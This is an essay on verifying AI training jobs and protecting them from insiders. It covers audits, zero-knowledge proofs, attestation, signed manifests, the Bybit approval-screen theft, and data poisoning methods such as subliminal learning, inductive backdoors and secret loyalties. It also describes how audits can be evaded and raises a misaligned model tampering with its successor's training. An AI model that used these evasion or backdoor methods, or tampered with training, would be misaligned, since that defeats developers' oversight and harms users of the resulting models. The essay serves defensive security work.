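Statistics may still help a verifier choose where to look. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight change were, and drew most of the checks from the top 15%. This cut the median audit time by 49% when an attacker had quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, and by 67% at ten steps. When the attacker had skipped five weight updates, the audit took 38% longer. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real verifier wouldn't have. An insider can also falsify the reported numbers so that the altered steps look ordinary.

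The random choice of what to check has to come after the job has committed to its log, for instance by sending the digests to a separate server. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier reveals the choices one pass at a time, the trainer will know when the last check is over and can fake the rest without being caught. Revealing them only at the end means storing every checkpoint until then, which for the example job is 1,000 checkpoints of 96 gigabytes each, or 96 terabytes.

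The verifier also needs the chain of segment digests, or an insider could supply segments from an honest run and release a different model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. To make one for a training step, a program translates the step into a large set of equations over a finite field like the one used for the running total of training records. The trainer commits to all the intermediate values, then produces a short proof that they satisfy every equation. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without the data, the weights or a GPU. Unlike random re-running, these proofs can cover every training step.

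The difficulty is the time the trainer needs to produce a proof. Chantasantitam and colleagues' EVOLVE paper cites proofs that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training, and those were for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no answer. For an image network with 10 million weights, Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof that took 22 minutes for one step on 16 images. Their own method trained and audited the same step in about 6 seconds. At 22 minutes a step, proving the example job's 6,000 steps would take three months, even if its model were 800 times smaller.

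Neural network training is hard to prove partly because the proof system works with whole numbers in a finite field, while training uses floating-point numbers and nonlinear functions. The proof system has to approximate both.

The fine-tuning proofs by Akgül and colleagues enforce the quotas for each data source and also cover the preprocessing, the data licences, the choice of batches, the optimizer's update rule and the public model from which training starts. The system folds the proofs for individual steps into one final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The tests used texts of 2,048 tokens, and the approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

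The reported 17 to 31 seconds per step is far less than the 22 minutes for the much smaller image network. The researchers trained only a small add-on, which reduces the number of weight updates to prove, but computing those updates still requires a pass through the full model. The gap is large enough that a company should reproduce the result before relying on it.

A proof covers only what its equations describe. If they leave out the step that removes personal data, a valid proof doesn't show whether the job ran that step.

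### Re-running compared with attestation

Attestation and re-running reveal different things, as a few events during the example run illustrate:

| What happened | Attestation quote | Re-run of the affected segment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone exploited a bug in a library to change weights in memory | Normal | Different weights |
| Someone used a stolen chip key to forge the quote for a job with other settings | Normal | Different weights |
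| A faulty GPU made an arithmetic error | Normal | Different weights |
| An unapproved program trained the model correctly and also copied the chats to an outside server | Unexpected digest | Same weights |

Re-running can detect a departure from the manifest, whatever caused it, if it changed the weights in a segment the verifier checks. The verifier can do this months later, on machines that had no part in the original run. But re-running can't reveal anything that left the weights unchanged, such as data theft. It also comes too late to keep the chats from an unapproved program, which a key service can do.

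Attestation also covers every segment, but it records only the software that each machine loaded. It requires less of the verifier, too. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL\*M so that a verifier never has to see the dataset or the weights. Anyone who re-runs a segment needs both, along with suitable GPUs. That rules out many outside auditors, and inside the company it means giving more people access to customers' chats.

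The verifier's machines need to be independent too. If the infrastructure lead administers both clusters, the lead could alter the re-run as easily as the original. The company could have another team re-run the segments, or it could rent machines from a cloud provider and use confidential virtual machines to prevent the provider's staff from reading the chats.

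## What can still go wrong when every hash matches?

Provenance, attestation and re-running all compare a job with the signed manifest, so they don't help if the manifest describes a harmful job. The cluster admits the job, the key service releases the chats, and a re-run reproduces the weights exactly. Approvers might sign such a manifest because their screens showed something else, because reading the files doesn't reveal the harm, or because they want the harmful job to run.

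### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit's wallet released money only after at least three people had signed, and the thieves got those signatures without forging any.

The attackers worked through a website run by Safe{Wallet}, an outside company. Safe{Wallet}'s investigation with the security firm Mandiant, summarised in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), found that the attackers broke into the laptop of one of the company's few developers with high-level access. They used the developer's cloud sessions at times that matched the developer's schedule, and put a malicious script on the website from 19 to 21 February. Two other security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, also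 traced the theft to a Safe{Wallet} developer's machine, according to DL News.

According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the script worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the script saved a copy and sent a different transaction to be signed. It then put the original transfer back on the page, next to the new signature. The substituted transaction changed which program controlled the wallet, and the attackers' program let them empty it.

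The signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold signing keys and have their own screens. Rivas and colleagues didn't know what Bybit's devices displayed, so they reproduced the transactions on common wallets. The important part of both the real and the substituted transaction appeared as long hexadecimal strings. The clearest difference was a field called `operation`, which was 1 instead of 0, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

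Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which traced the stolen money, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and admitted he hadn't fully checked it, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) blames the design of wallets, which engineers built for computers to verify rather than for people to interpret.

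The same attack would work on the example job. Someone who controls the company's approval website could show the two leads the resolved settings file with the line "remove personal data: yes", but send their signing keys a manifest that contains `90b2…c6d1`, the digest of the file in which that line is "no". If both leads sign, every later check passes because the file's digest matches the one in the signed manifest, and the company trains its model on customers' names and addresses. Requiring a third signature wouldn't help if the third approver used the same website.

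### What approvers need to see

A trustworthy display has to start from the exact manifest that the approver is about to sign. It should fetch each file by its digest, recompute the digest and show the file's contents. It should run on a separate system, maintained by people who can't change the approval website or submit the job. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* describes an earlier theft from Radiant Capital, in which attackers had taken over several developers' computers. Neither inspecting the interface nor simulating the transaction revealed that the transaction had been swapped. A second display on the same laptop may therefore be as compromised as the first.

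Approvers also need to see what changed since the last run they approved. For the tampered manifest, an honest display might show this:

| Item | Last approved run | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | | 2 files changed, 31 lines |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Remove personal data | yes | **no** |
| Dataset | 228 files | 240 files; 12 new, with a random sample to read |
| Starting checkpoint | `base-8b` | No change |
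| Network destinations | 3 | No change |

This display takes a minute to read, whereas the resolved settings file might have hundreds of lines. But an insider can still make a large change in small steps. If each run cut the share of refusal examples by a fifth, the share would fall from one in ten to about one in ninety after ten runs, and no single comparison would look alarming. The display should also compare the run with a fixed baseline, such as the first version the leads reviewed in full.

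The signing device should show the manifest's full digest, and the approver must compare all of it with the one on the separate display. A shortened form such as `e48a…5f13` contains only eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. An attacker could add a meaningless comment to a harmful file and vary it until those eight characters matched, which takes about 4 billion attempts, or a few seconds on one GPU.

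Some checks don't depend on anyone's attention. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that compared transactions with fixed policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. The training company could similarly reject any manifest that turns off the removal of personal data, no matter who signed it, and require a separate procedure for exceptions. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) goes further by having independent signers each decode the exact bytes and check what the transaction would do. The two leads could each check a manifest with a program written by a different team, so that an attacker would have to compromise both programs.

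### Training data that looks harmless

An approver with a perfect display and unlimited time could still miss harm in the data. In 2025 researchers reported an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns in a blog post that an attacker could pass on harmful behaviour in the same way.

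The effect occurs only if both models derive from the same base model. A plausible explanation is that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's weights. Training a student with nearly the same weights to imitate the numbers would then move its weights toward the teacher's in other respects too.

In the example job, an insider could fine-tune a copy of `base-8b` to favour one supplier, have it write 100,000 ordinary support chats that never mention the supplier, and add them to the dataset. The approvers could read every chat without finding anything wrong. The company can reduce this risk by recording which model wrote each example and excluding text from models related to the one being trained, unless someone has vetted the text's origin.

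Data that people wrote can also have hidden effects. Banerjee describes researchers who fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model took on a broadly harmful Hitler persona. They also trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. Researchers call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from data that need not contain either.

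Automated readers don't solve the problem. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for IAPS, cites an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors, subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer in training data.

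### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. A subverted model may have a general political bias, a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase, or a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty would scheme for its principal, such as a government or an executive, in any situation, with no trigger needed.

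The evidence is strongest for backdoors, which researchers have created many times in experiments, including the one that needed only 250 poisoned documents. Evidence from deployed models is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator deliberately backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories, but their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. In an earlier post, Banerjee wrote that Pliny's widely shared jailbreak prompts had accidentally given a different model, xAI's Grok 4, a trigger, and that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning public repositories.

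Banerjee also doubts the scenario that opens both the post and the report, in which a coding model inserts vulnerabilities whenever it detects American software. He thinks testing before release would probably reveal a backdoor that activates so often. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only text that contains the phrase.

The concern about secret loyalties is mostly a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone, but could gain them in the near future. Banerjee says the danger depends on training being able to reliably instil such a disposition and on its presence being hard to prove. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain.

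*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, explains why a loyalty could matter so much. If AI systems did most of the research at an AI company, one disloyal model could tamper with the training of its successors and pass the loyalty on. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. The note reports no experiments.

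### Recommendations for training infrastructure

Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations overlap with the mechanisms for binding a manifest to a job. They recommend storing datasets on media that nobody can overwrite, requiring several people to authorise changes, re-hashing the data periodically, and logging every filter and transformation. They also recommend that companies regularly check that the model serving customers has the approved digest.

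Banerjee and Aarne also propose protecting the filters that remove poisoned data, since an insider who understands a filter can write data that passes it. They suggest having separate teams work on different stages so that few people know the whole process, but acknowledge that this would slow the work and concentrate power in the people who do know it. A company can also plant known malicious samples and check that the filter removes them.

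A filter may do little on its own to stop data poisoning. If 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each are enough for a backdoor, and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as many, or 250,000 documents. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029% of the text.

Their most demanding suggestion is to store the weights, gradients, optimizer state and data batch at every training step, which they expect would create a major storage bottleneck. Even the example job would need 576 terabytes for its weights and optimizer state alone. Storing only a digest of each step, for use in a re-run, would take less than 200 kilobytes.

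Forethought describes three levels of protection. In Plan C, a company only audits the finished model. Plan B also prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Forethought suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, but cites no survey or inspection. A company that bound its manifests to its jobs and released only the models those jobs produced would have most of Plan A. It would still need good audits, because a tamper-proof record can include poisoned data.

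### Do defenders have the advantage?

Forethought thinks defenders under Plan A are in a strong position. The attacker has to plant the poison before training ends, while the company can act afterwards, with more computing power and a complete copy of the data. It can filter the data again, test for particular loyalties, and train the model further to remove what the attacker planted. If the company doesn't know the attacker's password, it might train ten of its own into the model and then train them out, hoping this also removes the attacker's.

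Banerjee suggests a more direct method. If the company knows its record of the data is complete, it can run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. A trigger hidden in the data would then activate the backdoor during the test and reveal both. He expects this to be expensive, and the testers may have to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, though he thinks only a few kinds are dangerous. The test would be affordable for the million chats in the example job, but far less so for a pretraining dataset.

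The method fails if the trigger isn't in the data. The facts about the good Terminator didn't have to mention 1984, so replaying them might never activate the evil one. Defenders also lose the advantage of acting last if an insider can alter the model after the final audit, or can see the audits in advance and practise against them. Forethought presents password removal and similar techniques as open research questions, so they give reason to expect that defenders could win but don't show that they do.

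Binding the manifest helps in either case. An insider who can add data after approval can use a simple attack. If every example has to be in the signed dataset, the insider has to use one of the harder methods and leaves a permanent copy of the poisoned examples, which investigators can find when better detection techniques exist.

### Who could defeat each mechanism

Every mechanism relies on people who hold signing keys, maintain reference values, edit policies and grant exceptions. The table assumes that the company follows the usual advice and requires a second person for sensitive changes.

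| Mechanism | Two people who could defeat it together | When one person is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the manifest | The safety lead and the infrastructure lead | Someone controls the display both leads use, or can edit the list of approvers alone |
| Review of the training code | The author and the reviewer | Someone can exempt their own change |
| Comparison before launch | The editor of the cluster's policy and the reviewer of the edit | An administrator can switch the check off |
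| Key release | The editor of the key's conditions and the reviewer of the edit | The editor needs no review |
| Provenance, with segments re-run elsewhere | The administrators of the two clusters | One person administers both |
| Hardware attestation | A technician who extracts a chip's key and an engineer who forges a quote with it | Someone can change the reference values alone |

The later checks compare the job to the manifest, so an attacker who gets a harmful manifest signed can pass them without compromising the hardware or the keys. The company should therefore protect the approval display and the list of approvers at least as carefully as the GPUs.

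If the invented company's infrastructure lead approves manifests, runs the cluster and maintains the reference values, one person appears in most rows of the table, and the two-person rules protect much less than they seem to. The company could instead choose an approver with no administrative rights. If it has too few people to separate every role, separating approval from administration is probably the most useful place to start.

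Requiring two signatures adds protection only if both signers are free to refuse. Banerjee and Aarne consider executives a particular risk because they often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence reviews of their own conduct. A chief executive who can dismiss both leads may be able to get any manifest signed. One approver could instead report to an independent committee of the board, which would also receive a list of every exception. Logging exceptions, as Google does with its emergency overrides, helps only if someone outside the chain of command reads the log.

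### Code that AI systems wrote

Approvers also have to judge training code that AI may have written entirely. Banerjee and Aarne cite company statements that AI generates 25–30% of new code at major technology companies. They add that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

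This makes review slower than writing. If AI agents change 20,000 lines of the training program between two runs and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading the changes would take about 67 hours, longer than the example job runs. The leads would probably skim the code or rely on a summary by another AI model. If they rely on the summary, they see only what that model shows them, as with Safe{Wallet}'s website.

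If the same model writes the code and reviews it, a backdoor in the model could affect both, so the company shouldn't count that model as both of the parties that a review requires. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from several developers to check each other's work. They also list misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as possible attackers, since a model that helps build its successor has an opportunity to tamper with it. An AI agent that can edit training code should therefore not be able to approve manifests or change reference values.

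### Outside auditors

The US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets dates for a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that they signed with President Trump in September, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The commitments the White House published in December don't mention training provenance. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors' task is "to monitor model safety". The companies also promised internal controls that monitor their models' alignment and prevent them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls concern how a finished model behaves, and an auditor could check them without seeing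 a training record.

The auditors' work could still include provenance. The companies are due to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and those standards could cover training records. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

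An auditor with access to training records couldn't read them all. If a company ran 400 large jobs in a year and the auditor examined 30 at random, the chance of examining a particular bad job would be 7.5%. The auditor would do better to start with jobs that used an exception, changed approvers or ran while someone was editing the policy.

An auditor also can't find an unrecorded job by checking the records alone. The auditor could compare the signed records with the cluster's usage meters, as long as the people who run the jobs can't edit the meters. If the meters showed 900,000 GPU-hours and the signed records accounted for 860,000, the missing 40,000 would be enough for 26 jobs the size of the example.
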